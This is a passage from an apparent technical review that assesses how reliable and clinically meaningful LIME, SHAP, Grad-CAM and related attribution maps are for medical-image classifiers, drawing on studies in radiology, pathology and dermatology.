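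Retraining the classifier adds another source of variation. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, each with different random starting weights. The mean AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They compared the maps from 12 attribution methods, including Shapley sampling but not LIME. For most methods, maps from networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest at 0.29, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the highest at 0.82.

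The researchers regard this variation as evidence that the methods are unreliable. But some of it may reflect real differences between the networks, because two equally accurate networks can learn to use different parts of a heartbeat. Agreement between maps doesn't prove that they are faithful to the network either. SmoothGrad produced the most consistent maps. But its maps, like those of two other methods, still resembled the originals after the researchers replaced all the network's learned weights with random ones, so part of that consistency must come from the ECG itself.

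Different methods applied to the same network disagreed even more. Closely related methods could match well, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. These families measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value averages over the effects of large ones, so both can be correct even when their maps look nothing alike. A statement such as "the model relies on this part" is therefore incomplete without the name of the method.

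### Three classifiers for lung CT

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, drew a strong conclusion from disagreement between LIME maps. They trained three networks to detect cancer on 1,190 lung CT images: a small convolutional network, a larger one (ResNet50) already trained on ImageNet, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Their accuracies were 97.91%, 98.61% and 93.75%, and the correlations between their predicted probabilities were about 0.99 or higher. They then ran LIME on each network with 1,000 masks and the same regions, and correlated the resulting maps.

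| Pair of networks | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network and ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Small convolutional network and vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| ResNet50 and vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.24 |

They infer that the networks reach nearly the same answers through fundamentally different visual reasoning. That may be true, and segmentation can't explain the difference because all three networks used the same regions. But they report no repeated LIME runs on a single network, so the reader can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

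A standard correction estimates how much sampling error lowers the correlation between two networks' maps. If each run has its own independent sampling error, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between two runs on one network. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.24. If repeated runs correlate at 0.9, the true correlation is about 0.27, and the networks really do have different maps. If repeated runs correlate at 0.5, the true correlation is 0.48. If they correlate at only 0.24, the underlying maps could be identical.

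Even without noise, the low correlations wouldn't establish that the networks use different parts of an intact scan. LIME tests the networks on images with about half their regions replaced, and three networks that agree on intact scans may respond differently to the altered images. The predictions also agree less than one would expect from the figure of 0.99. Given their accuracies, ResNet50 and the vision transformer must have assigned different labels to at least 4.9% of the test images.

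Poudel and Veksler also report that the highlighted regions lay mostly outside the lungs whenever a network misclassified a scan, and mostly inside when it was correct. If this holds up, it would be a useful warning sign. But the three networks made only about a dozen errors between them on a test set of about 10% of the images, and the paper does not measure how much of each map fell outside the lungs. Some of these maps may also have an innocent explanation. If a network finds no tumour in a scan, no part of the lung may have a large coefficient, and the top regions could then be almost anywhere.

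Several easy checks could distinguish between these possibilities. Running LIME ten times on each network would measure the noise, and retraining each network with new starting weights would show how much maps vary within one design. To test whether a network relies on tissue outside the lungs, researchers could replace that tissue with the same area from other patients' scans and count how many predictions change. They could then do the same for the lungs.

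## Why a region is not a diagnostic concept

Radiologists explain a diagnosis by naming what they see. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees, and 44 of the 46 said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. When asked what makes a model explainable, 79% of the senior radiologists chose heat maps and 86% chose standard radiological terms. LIME and SHAP can produce heat maps, but even a perfectly faithful heat map doesn't provide those terms.

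### Two classifiers with the same map

The argument rests on two premises. One is that LIME and the model-agnostic forms of SHAP learn about a classifier only from $v(S)$, its output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The other premise is that two classifiers can respond to different properties of the same region and still have the same $v$. If they do, their attributions are also the same:

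$$v_1(S) = v_2(S) \text{ for every } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_j(v_1) = \phi_j(v_2) \text{ for every region } j.$$

So the map can't identify which property a classifier used.

Suppose every part of a mole is both dark and coarsely textured, while the skin around it is pale and smooth. A colour classifier gives plain skin a score of 0.10 for "malignant" and adds as much as 0.70, in proportion to the area of dark skin. A texture classifier does the same for coarse skin. In this example, LIME and SHAP replace hidden regions with pale, smooth skin.

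| Altered copy | Colour classifier | Texture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mole visible | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half of the mole hidden | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Whole mole hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Texture smoothed, colour kept | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Colour lightened, texture kept | 0.10 | 0.80 |

LIME and SHAP can produce only the first three kinds of copy, and on those the classifiers always agree, so using more masks, smaller regions or scores for pairs of regions would not help. This differs from the earlier problem that 50 coefficients cannot describe $10^{15}$ outputs, because here even the complete list of outputs doesn't contain the answer.

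The argument assumes that the replacement removes both the mole's colour and its texture. LIME's default, which fills a region with its mean colour, would remove the texture but keep the dark colour, so the mole would score zero for the colour classifier and high for the texture classifier. But someone who saw only the colour classifier's blank map couldn't tell whether the classifier used the mole's colour or ignored the mole.

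Gradient-based methods and DeepSHAP use the network's internal computations, so they could give the two classifiers different maps, but those maps would still show only locations in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classifiers, whose heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. A viewer can only guess whether the prediction depended on a colour, a texture, the shape of a body part or the relative position of the parts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same point about attribution methods in general.

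### How concepts occupy an image

How much a region score can reveal about a concept depends on how the concept appears in the image. Sometimes two signs appear in the same place. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. A high score at the edge of the lung can show that something there affects the output, but not whether it is fluid or air.

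Other signs spread over much of the image. Suppose faint shadowing covers both lungs and a classifier's score rises from 0.10 to 0.80 in proportion to the affected area. If the software divides the lungs into 40 equal regions, LIME and SHAP give each region an importance of 0.0175. The five regions that LIME users usually look at would cover an arbitrary eighth of the affected area. The sum of all 40 importances would correctly show that the lungs matter, but a classifier that measured the lungs' average brightness could produce the same map.

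Asymmetry is a relation between distant parts. A simple detector might return 1 if the left half of a centred mole differs from the right half, and 0 if they match. For an asymmetrical mole, covering one half with healthy skin leaves the output at 1 because the halves still differ, while covering both lowers it to 0. SHAP therefore gives each half 0.5, as it would for a detector that returns 1 whenever any part of a mole is visible. For a symmetrical mole, covering either half raises the output from 0 to 1 and covering both returns it to 0, so each half gets a SHAP value of 0 even though the output depends on both.

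To draw asymmetry, *SketchXplain* reflects the lesion across its long and short axes and highlights the pixels where the lesion and its reflection don't overlap. Finding those pixels requires the lesion's whole outline.

The cardiothoracic ratio causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier returns this ratio, which is 14/27 = 0.52 for a heart 14 cm wide in a chest 27 cm wide. Hiding the heart gives 0. Hiding strips along the chest wall makes the chest look 25 cm wide and raises the ratio to 0.56. With the heart and the strips as the two players, SHAP gives the heart 0.54 and the strips −0.02. If a second classifier measured only the heart's width and also returned 0.52 for this X-ray, SHAP would give the heart 0.52 and the strips 0. The two maps would look almost identical, although only the first classifier would change its answer if the same heart lay in a wider chest.

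*Where is the Model Looking At* (2020) reports gradient-based maps for a photograph of an Il-76 aircraft. The maps for "swept wing" and "engine" marked the right parts, but the map for "aspect ratio" shifted to the tail. The paper's explanation is that the network can't understand such an abstract attribute. That may be right, but aspect ratio is a proportion and has no single location, so even a network that measured it correctly might produce an odd map.

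Finally, some signs are absences. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the absence of lung markings, the fine branching shadows of blood vessels, near the chest wall. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 if it finds such an empty area and 0.10 otherwise. If occlusion replaces regions with black, covering the empty area changes almost nothing in the image. The output stays at 0.90, and the area that decided the diagnosis gets a score of zero. Replacing it with normal lung would lower the output to 0.10 and give the area a score of 0.80. On a healthy X-ray, a black patch near the chest wall could create the sign, which would give that piece of normal lung a score of −0.80.

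Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) report a similar problem with breast ultrasound in *LCE*. Their network gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign, apparently because benign tumours look like the black replacement patches. If the network gave a real benign tumour a probability of 99%, the SHAP values for the whole image would add up to only 0.03. Kong and colleagues switched to random pixels with the same mean and variance as the dataset. This avoids patches that look like tumours, though noise is also unlike a real scan.

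Other methods describe absences directly. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) looks for a change that would have produced a different diagnosis. In one example, the classifier called a lesion a melanoma but would have called it a nevus if the lesion had been rounder. This explanation refers to a missing roundness, which no region contains.

### The causal-learning study

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, tried to identify which properties of an image matter to a network's prediction, rather than which regions. They started with images that people had labelled with named features. They then used an algorithm called FCI to test which features were still statistically linked to the network's predictions after accounting for other features. From the pattern of links, FCI infers whether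 a feature is a cause of the prediction, shares a hidden common cause with it, or could be either.

The first test used 5,000 artificial images with a known right answer. Vertical bars and circles determined the label, while rectangles tended to appear with circles. The list of features omitted circles, as an incomplete set of expert labels might. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and attributed the link with rectangles to a hidden common cause.

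For the bird experiment, they trained a network that sorted photographs into nine groups with 87% accuracy, and described each bird by 26 attributes. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. It most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes of the predictions, followed by tail shape.

The X-ray experiment used 120 images with pneumonia and 119 with no reported findings. The network was about 75% accurate. Across 100 resampled datasets, the method consistently identified effusion, infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) as possible causes. Pneumothorax was not among them, so the method distinguished it from effusion even though both can affect the same part of the chest.

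They then ran LIME and DeepSHAP on the same networks with default settings. The maps highlighted parts of the birds or large sections of the lungs, but didn't show whether a wing's shape or pattern mattered, or which of several lung problems did. This fits the argument above, but the comparison uses selected examples and doesn't measure how often the maps failed. It also compares explanations of single images with a summary of behaviour over a whole dataset.

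The causal findings are less certain than the word "cause" implies, because Sani and colleagues counted an arrow as stable even when FCI couldn't rule out a hidden common cause. This is a real concern because the X-rays chosen for comparison had no reported findings, so effusion appeared only in the pneumonia group. Any network that recognised pneumonia better than chance would tend to give higher scores to images with effusion, even if it responded to something other than the effusion. Sani and colleagues suggest realistically adding or removing an effusion and checking whether the prediction changes, but they did not do this.

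### Can an expert read the sign off the place?

One objection is that a map doesn't need to name the sign, because a specialist can recognise it in the bright area. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a version of this with online participants who were not specialists. They saw images with a model's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted the model's answers on new images without maps. Each person took part in only one condition, unlike in the original husky-and-wolf study.

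The three tasks used a wolf-and-husky classifier that relied on the background, a classifier for two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, and a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last of three sessions.

| What participants saw during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
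|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| A map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Across the sessions, several of the six methods tested helped significantly with the wolves and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted parts of the two foxes looked too similar. Someone who knows that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width or their pointedness. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. This supports their explanation, but the three tasks also differed in other ways. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP.

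A viewer can sometimes infer from a highlighted region which property the classifier used, especially when the region has one obvious property, such as snow. A mole has many properties, and a dermatologist will naturally notice the ones that dermatologists use. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* reports that experts judged 89.4% of the highest-scoring pixels to represent clinical criteria such as asymmetry, irregular borders and pigment distribution. But a pixel can't be asymmetrical, so this judgement shows that the pixels lie where experts see such signs, not that the classifier uses them. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* acknowledges that its own comparison couldn't establish whether the methods and the experts had picked out the same features.

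### Changing a property instead of hiding a region

A stronger objection is that regions can be edited instead of hidden. Smoothing the mole's texture or lightening its colour separates the two classifiers in the first table. Hryniewska and colleagues used LIMEcraft to recolour a mole in this way. Sani and colleagues describe a non-medical case in which Google's image-labelling service called a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label became "monocular". The thermometer was still there, so hiding it could not have revealed the effect of skin colour.

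*Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI* (Stieler, Rabe and Bauer, 2021) built such edits into LIME. Their program changed a lesion's border or colour in small steps instead of hiding superpixels, and made 50 altered copies in each direction. It also rotated and shifted the image as controls, because neither should affect the diagnosis. They did not implement an edit for asymmetry.

For one nevus, the network's nevus score was 0.966. Adding brown patches or blurring the border lowered the score, as a dermatologist would expect. Making the colour more uniform and drawing a sharp outline around the mole should both have made it look more benign. The more uniform colour left the score unchanged, perhaps because it was already close to 1, but the outline lowered it. The network may have used the border differently from a dermatologist, or reacted to the artificial line.

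In one control, shifting the image of a melanoma that had scored 0.972 lowered the average score to 0.907. A colour edit that changed the score by a similar amount would therefore be weak evidence that the network used colour. Stieler and colleagues selected examples in which at least one edit reversed the diagnosis, so the results show that the method can work but not how often.

Generative models can make more realistic edits. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one that adds signs of disease to a healthy retinal photograph while preserving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. But even a realistic edit doesn't isolate a single property, because adding a lesion changes colour, texture and shape at once.

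This objection is valid, but it supports the argument about region scores, because separating two properties requires altered images that differ in those properties. Masks that only show or hide whole regions don't produce such images.

### When the model uses no expert concept

A third possibility is that the map is right but the expert's vocabulary doesn't describe the features the model uses. Colin and colleagues point out that scoring maps by their agreement with human annotations assumes that classifiers use human-like features, which they often don't. For example, SHAP correctly gave a high score to the skin that the earlier network used to correct for lighting, although no dermatologist would mark it.

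But a strange map isn't enough to show that a model uses something unfamiliar. The asymmetry detector uses a standard clinical sign, yet its SHAP map of a symmetrical mole is blank.

### Four causes of a mismatch

Stieler and colleagues' network correctly identified a nevus with a score of 0.999, but the maps from LIME, Grad-CAM and RISE (which averages the scores of randomly masked copies) marked the surrounding skin as important and not the nevus. They took this as evidence of a harmful correlation in the model. That may be right, but the mismatch could also come from the explainer, the use of regions, the expert's annotation or a combination of these causes.

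If the model is the cause, the network really depends on the skin, perhaps because benign moles in the training data came from patients with a particular skin tone. Researchers could test this by keeping each mole and replacing the skin around it with skin from other patients' photographs, blending the edges carefully. As a control, they could use similar skin from the same patient. If only the skin from other patients changes many predictions, the network depends on some property of the skin.

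If the explainer is the cause, the map misrepresents the effect of hiding the skin in the original photograph. To test this, researchers could rerun LIME with new masks and several replacements for the hidden regions, then hide the highest-scoring regions directly. The map is unreliable if the ranking keeps changing, or if hiding the top region has little effect with any realistic replacement. Random masks alone are an unlikely cause in this example, because Grad-CAM doesn't use them and also marked the skin.

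The regions themselves are the cause if the network uses a property that none of them contains, such as the mole's symmetry or uniform colour. The test is to keep the whole mole visible and change one property at a time, with rotations and shifts as controls. If making the mole less symmetrical lowers the nevus score much more than the controls do, while the mole's region scores stay near zero, the network uses the mole in a way that region scores can't show. Using smaller superpixels won't solve this.

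The annotation causes the mismatch with the map if it leaves out evidence that experts use. An outline of a mole records where the mole is, but a dermatologist may also look at the skin just outside it to judge how abruptly the pigment ends. To test whether the outline is too narrow, several dermatologists who haven't seen the map could mark everything they used for the diagnosis and name each sign. If they consistently include the skin that the map highlights, the outline left out relevant evidence.

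## How LIME and SHAP maps compare with expert judgement

Few studies separate those four causes. Most test only whether a map agrees with an expert, and many don't test even that. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that applied or proposed explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% evaluated the explanations only with computed measures, 8% had physicians assess them and 5% did both, so more than half did neither.

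### Measures of agreement

The most common measure is overlap. An expert outlines the evidence, software keeps the highest-scoring pixels of the map, and the researchers compare the two areas. If $X$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $A$ the set of annotated ones, the usual formulas are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|X \cap A|}{|X \cup A|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap A|}{|X| + |A|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for the Jaccard coefficient, which Schallner and colleagues used on malaria cells. IoU and Dice both run from 0 to 1, but Dice gives higher values for partial overlap. For example, a Dice of 0.40 corresponds to an IoU of 0.25, so readers may need to convert figures from different papers before comparing them.

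Where experts have drawn boxes instead of outlines, researchers can take the top few per cent of a map's pixels and calculate what share of the box they cover. Randomly chosen pixels making up 10% of the image would cover 10% of the box on average. The size of the box also limits the score, since the top 5% of pixels can cover at most a quarter of a box that fills a fifth of the image. A simpler measure, the hit rate, is how often a map's most important point lies inside the annotated area.

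Finally, researchers can show experts the maps and ask for a rating.

All of these measure plausibility, so a faithful map of a network that relies on ink beside a mole would score poorly on every one. A map can also score well without reflecting the network. For example, a map that highlights the entire image has an IoU equal to the share of the image that the annotation covers, so it scores 0.30 when the finding fills 30% of the image.

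### One radiologist and 60 chest X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) combined box capture with expert ratings in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. They trained an InceptionV3 network to assign chest X-rays one of six labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or enlarged heart. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that includes the radiologists' reports. They used 35,893 pairs of images and reports, keeping a tenth for testing.

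The paper gives the network's macro F1 score as 0.74, but its results table lists 0.631. F1 combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found), and macro F1 averages it over the labels. Either score means the network made many mistakes.

The box test used 921 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM often missed the boxes, and their highest-scoring pixels overlapped little with one another. But the network was trained on a different collection, so it may have been less accurate on these images than on its own test set.

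A radiologist with over ten years' experience then scored explanations for 40 X-rays with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly received 0, for both cancerous and healthy images. The radiologist said they often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. For one patient with an obvious mass at the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, LIME and Grad-CAM scored 0 and SHAP scored 1.

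The radiologist also scored three systems that give explanations in words. CXR-LLaVA is a language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. XCBs and XpertXAI predict named concepts and derive the diagnosis from them. XCBs learn their concepts from reports without expert help, whereas a radiologist chose XpertXAI's 17 concepts in about 20 minutes. XpertXAI presents its two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation. It scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of the cancerous ones, and the only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on cancerous images but did worse on healthy ones. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy images but often poorly on cancerous ones.

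Rafferty and colleagues also measured how well each system recovered the concepts in the original reports of 3,590 test X-rays. The paper's text and its table give different results.

| System | Precision (table) | Recall (table) | F1 (table) | F1 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| XCBs | 0.598 | 0.854 | 0.703 | 0.799 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.658 |

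The table is probably the safer source, because its F1 scores follow from its own precision and recall. Both sources rank the systems in the same order. However, the comparison favours XpertXAI, because the program that extracted the reference concepts from the reports also produced XpertXAI's training labels. The researchers also counted XpertXAI's top two concepts but XCBs' top five, and extra guesses lower precision when a report mentions only one or two concepts.

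The low scores for LIME and SHAP come from a single rater, and they don't show whether the explainers were poor or the network used the wrong evidence. If the InceptionV3 network responded to something outside the lungs, a faithful map would have scored 0. XpertXAI's high scores don't resolve this, because its explanations describe XpertXAI itself, a different and more accurate classifier with an F1 of 0.861 for the diagnosis. The format also matters, because "unremarkable" is clearly a suitable explanation for a healthy X-ray, but it is hard to say which part of a healthy X-ray a heat map should highlight.

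### Outlines on chest X-rays

In *SHAMSUL*, Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023) compared maps from LIME, KernelSHAP, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. LRP passes the network's output backwards through its layers to the pixels. The researchers' network was trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and they tested it on 234 images.

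Overlap was low throughout. LIME did best on oedema (fluid in the lungs), with an average IoU of 0.225. SHAP reached 0.301 for pneumothorax but gave no meaningful values for three findings. Grad-CAM's best average was 0.234 and LRP's was 0.178.

The hit rates are easier to interpret beside the network's AUROC for each finding, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Finding | Network's AUROC | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM | LRP |
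|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.373 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.89 | 0.271 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.381 |
| Lung opacity | 0.87 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.346 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.80 | 0.311 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.706 |
| Atelectasis | 0.53 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.315 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |

The network could barely recognise atelectasis or consolidation, so there was little for any explanation to locate. Pleural effusion is a better test because the network detected it well, yet LIME's hit rate was 0.015, or about one of the 67 X-rays with an effusion. Either LIME failed or the network recognised effusions by something other than the fluid, and the study's results cannot show which. LRP's hit rates were much higher, but Alam and colleagues attribute this to maps that covered most of the image, so the higher rates are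 not evidence of precision.

The abstract nevertheless says LIME has the "highest level of medical significance". The researchers based this judgement on their own reading of a few chosen images for two of the findings, and they acknowledge that no clinician assessed the maps. One of those images also shows that IoU can be higher for a map that highlights almost everything than for a more selective one. For the lung opacity that the network predicted most confidently, LIME covered part of one of the three outlined areas and had an IoU of 0.16, while SHAP highlighted almost the entire image and had an IoU of 0.23.

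Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so even a perfect map would not reach an IoU of 1. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) produced the outlines that Alam and colleagues used. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, they measured how much radiologists disagree by having others mark the same findings. They also tested seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion but not LIME or SHAP. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, though the gap between it and the radiologists was largest for small findings and complex shapes. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists, so disagreement among experts explains only part of the low overlap.

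### Tumours on brain scans

In the MRI study described earlier, Blake and colleagues also compared five methods with a radiologist's outlines. They used the 1,252 slices on which the network had correctly detected a tumour.

| Method | Mean Dice | Mean number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

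ReX is a query-based method that searches for a small part of the image that is enough on its own to produce the classification. Its lead shows that a method that doesn't use the network's weights can match an outline better than Grad-CAM does.

Blake and colleagues left almost all settings at their defaults because a clinician would have no basis for changing them. This is a fair test of the software as most people would use it, but a harsh test of LIME as a method. LIME's default regions and mean-colour replacement suited these scans badly, so at least part of its poor result comes from the explainer.

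The researchers turned the maps from SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM into areas by gradually adding the highest-scoring pixels until the network, given only those pixels, predicted "tumour". Each area was therefore sufficient for the network's prediction, even where it matched the radiologist's outline poorly. The network may have responded to tissue elsewhere in the brain, or to the odd appearance of a mostly hidden scan. A low Dice score alone doesn't show that these maps were unfaithful.

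### Lymph nodes, from selected pictures to measurements

The most favourable results come from small patches of lymph-node tissue. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2019) looked at about forty patches and published LIME maps of ten tumour patches for each of two networks. They found that the highlighted areas generally lay inside the tumour that pathologists had marked, and concluded that the networks followed at least some basic premises of the human approach to the task.

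The pictures give only weak support for this. According to the paper, the marked tumour covered all or nearly all of six of the ten patches, so almost any map of those six would lie inside it. Only the other four are much use for judging location. The researchers also noticed enlarged, irregular nuclei in many highlighted areas, which pathologists treat as a sign of cancer. But a map can't show that the networks responded to the shape of the nuclei and not, for instance, to their paler colour. The researchers call for pathologists to assess the maps.

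In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026), one of the researchers behind the earlier study, measured the overlap (IoU) between the maps and expert annotations on 2,847 patches instead of judging it by eye. He tested faithfulness separately with a deletion test, reported as the average drop in the network's probability. The IoU figures below are for the most accurate of three networks, and the drops are averages over all three.

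| Method | IoU with pathologists' marks | Average drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

LIME and SHAP maps match the experts' judgement far better here than on chest X-rays or brain scans. Averaged LIME and DeepSHAP did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM++ in overlap, although LIME with square grids did significantly worse. DeepSHAP ranked first for faithfulness but third for overlap, so the map that best matches the pathologists' judgement may not be the one that best predicts the network's behaviour.

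Several features of the study raise the overlap figures or make them hard to interpret. Costa da Silva included only tumour patches that the network had classified correctly, and left out maps that were almost blank. Where tumour fills most of a patch, a map that highlights everything would score close to 1. A faithful map can also score low, because a patch counts as "tumour" only if there is tumour in its central square, a ninth of its area. If tumour filled the whole patch and the network used only that square, which the labelling rule encourages, a completely faithful map would have an IoU of 0.11.

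The paper also reports that more accurate networks had more plausible maps, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network. It presents this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned diagnostically relevant features. But the 15 combinations include only three networks, and three accuracy levels are too few to establish a trend. Alam and colleagues found no such relationship across findings on chest X-rays, where the best localization method was not more accurate for the findings that the network detected better.

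### Two radiologists and ten mammograms

A second rating study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, 2022), applied LIME, SHAP and RISE to a network that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. Two of its authors also worked on XpertXAI. Two radiologists independently scored the maps for five benign and five malignant mammograms from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement), and neither gave any map a 3.

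| Method | First radiologist's mean | Second radiologist's mean | Scores of 0, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 | 13 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 | 9 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8 |

The paper concludes that RISE performed best, and suggests this is because it doesn't divide the image into superpixels. But RISE's lead comes entirely from the first radiologist's scores, and the second radiologist gave SHAP the highest mean score. The two gave identical scores to only 17 of the 30 maps. LIME's poor result is more consistent. Nine of its ten scores for the malignant tumours were 0.

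Both radiologists noted that the maps picked out fragments of a tumour along with many irrelevant areas, and took no account of the shape of a mass, its margin or the density of the tissue. A better map might fix the location errors, but even one that covered exactly the tumour would not address the other criticism, because region scores don't identify features such as the margin.

The researchers assumed that the explainers were at fault because the network was accurate and the three methods disagreed, with any two sharing on average only 22% to 28% of their most important pixels. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation, and there is some reason to doubt it. All three methods performed badly on the same images, often by highlighting the black background around an irregularly shaped breast. The mammograms came from two collections that look different, and if one contained a larger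 share of malignant tumours, features of the background could have helped the network classify the images. The network's 96% accuracy on 56 test images doesn't rule this out.

### Two dermatologists and 100 melanomas

The melanoma study *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* reports much better results. Two dermatologists graded 100 photographs that a network had correctly classified as melanoma, and then graded the maps from LIME and four Grad-CAM-type methods. They used a three-point scale for asymmetry, border and colour. According to the abstract, agreement was 93.6% for Grad-CAM and 89.8% for LIME.

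Those figures combine total and partial agreement. Total agreement was 40.0% for Grad-CAM and 35.6% for LIME. For asymmetry and border, the photograph and the map each received a grade of 0, 1 or 2, and a difference of one grade counted as partial agreement. If someone chose both grades at random, they would match exactly in three of nine combinations and differ by one in another four:

$$P(\text{total}) = \tfrac{3}{9} \approx 33\%, \qquad P(\text{total or partial}) = \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 78\%.$$

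A map that always received the middle grade would have zero disagreement with the dermatologists. For borders, LIME's total agreement was 34.7%, close to the random figure.

LIME did best on asymmetry, with 57.5% total agreement. The paper's explanation is that LIME's patchwork of superpixels almost never looks symmetrical, and neither do most melanomas, so the grades would match even if the map were unrelated to the lesion's asymmetry. For colour, where the dermatologists compared the location of the abnormal colours with the bright parts of the map, LIME's total agreement was only 14.5%. Another program had also removed most of the surrounding skin from each photograph before the network processed it, so the maps could highlight little besides the lesion.

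When the dermatologists ranked the five methods by preference, one put LIME fourth and the other put it last. They found its patches hard to interpret, and one pointed out that similar-looking areas of skin had different scores for no apparent reason. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ shared the top two places.

### Which of several scans holds the evidence

On many medical images, a heat map has to do more than mark the right location, even for a doctor who only wants to know where to look. A brain MRI examination includes several versions of the same slice, each making different tissue stand out. Jin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish lower-grade from higher-grade brain tumours using four versions, and asked six neurosurgeons to rate heat maps from 0 to 10. One neurosurgeon spent 90% of the reading time on a single version, taken after an injection of contrast agent. One map located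 the tumour very well, but the neurosurgeon who rated it took off marks because it emphasised the wrong version.

The researchers turned this preference into a measure. If $w_m$ is the importance of version $m$ to the network and $s_m$ is the share of the map's total score on that version that falls inside the tumour, the measure is

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

Suppose the four weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4, and a map places 80% of its score inside the tumour on every version except the one with weight 0.5, where it places 20%. Its MSFI is 0.50, whereas a plain average over the four versions would be 0.65. The weights come from Shapley values, with the four versions as players and the network's accuracy as the payoff. The measure therefore partly reflects faithfulness, because the weights describe the network, but people still draw the outline of the tumour.

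One evaluation of 16 methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, concluded that none met the two clinical requirements, which were that a map should reflect how the model reaches its decision and that it should help a doctor recognise a poor decision.

### Whether maps help clinicians decide

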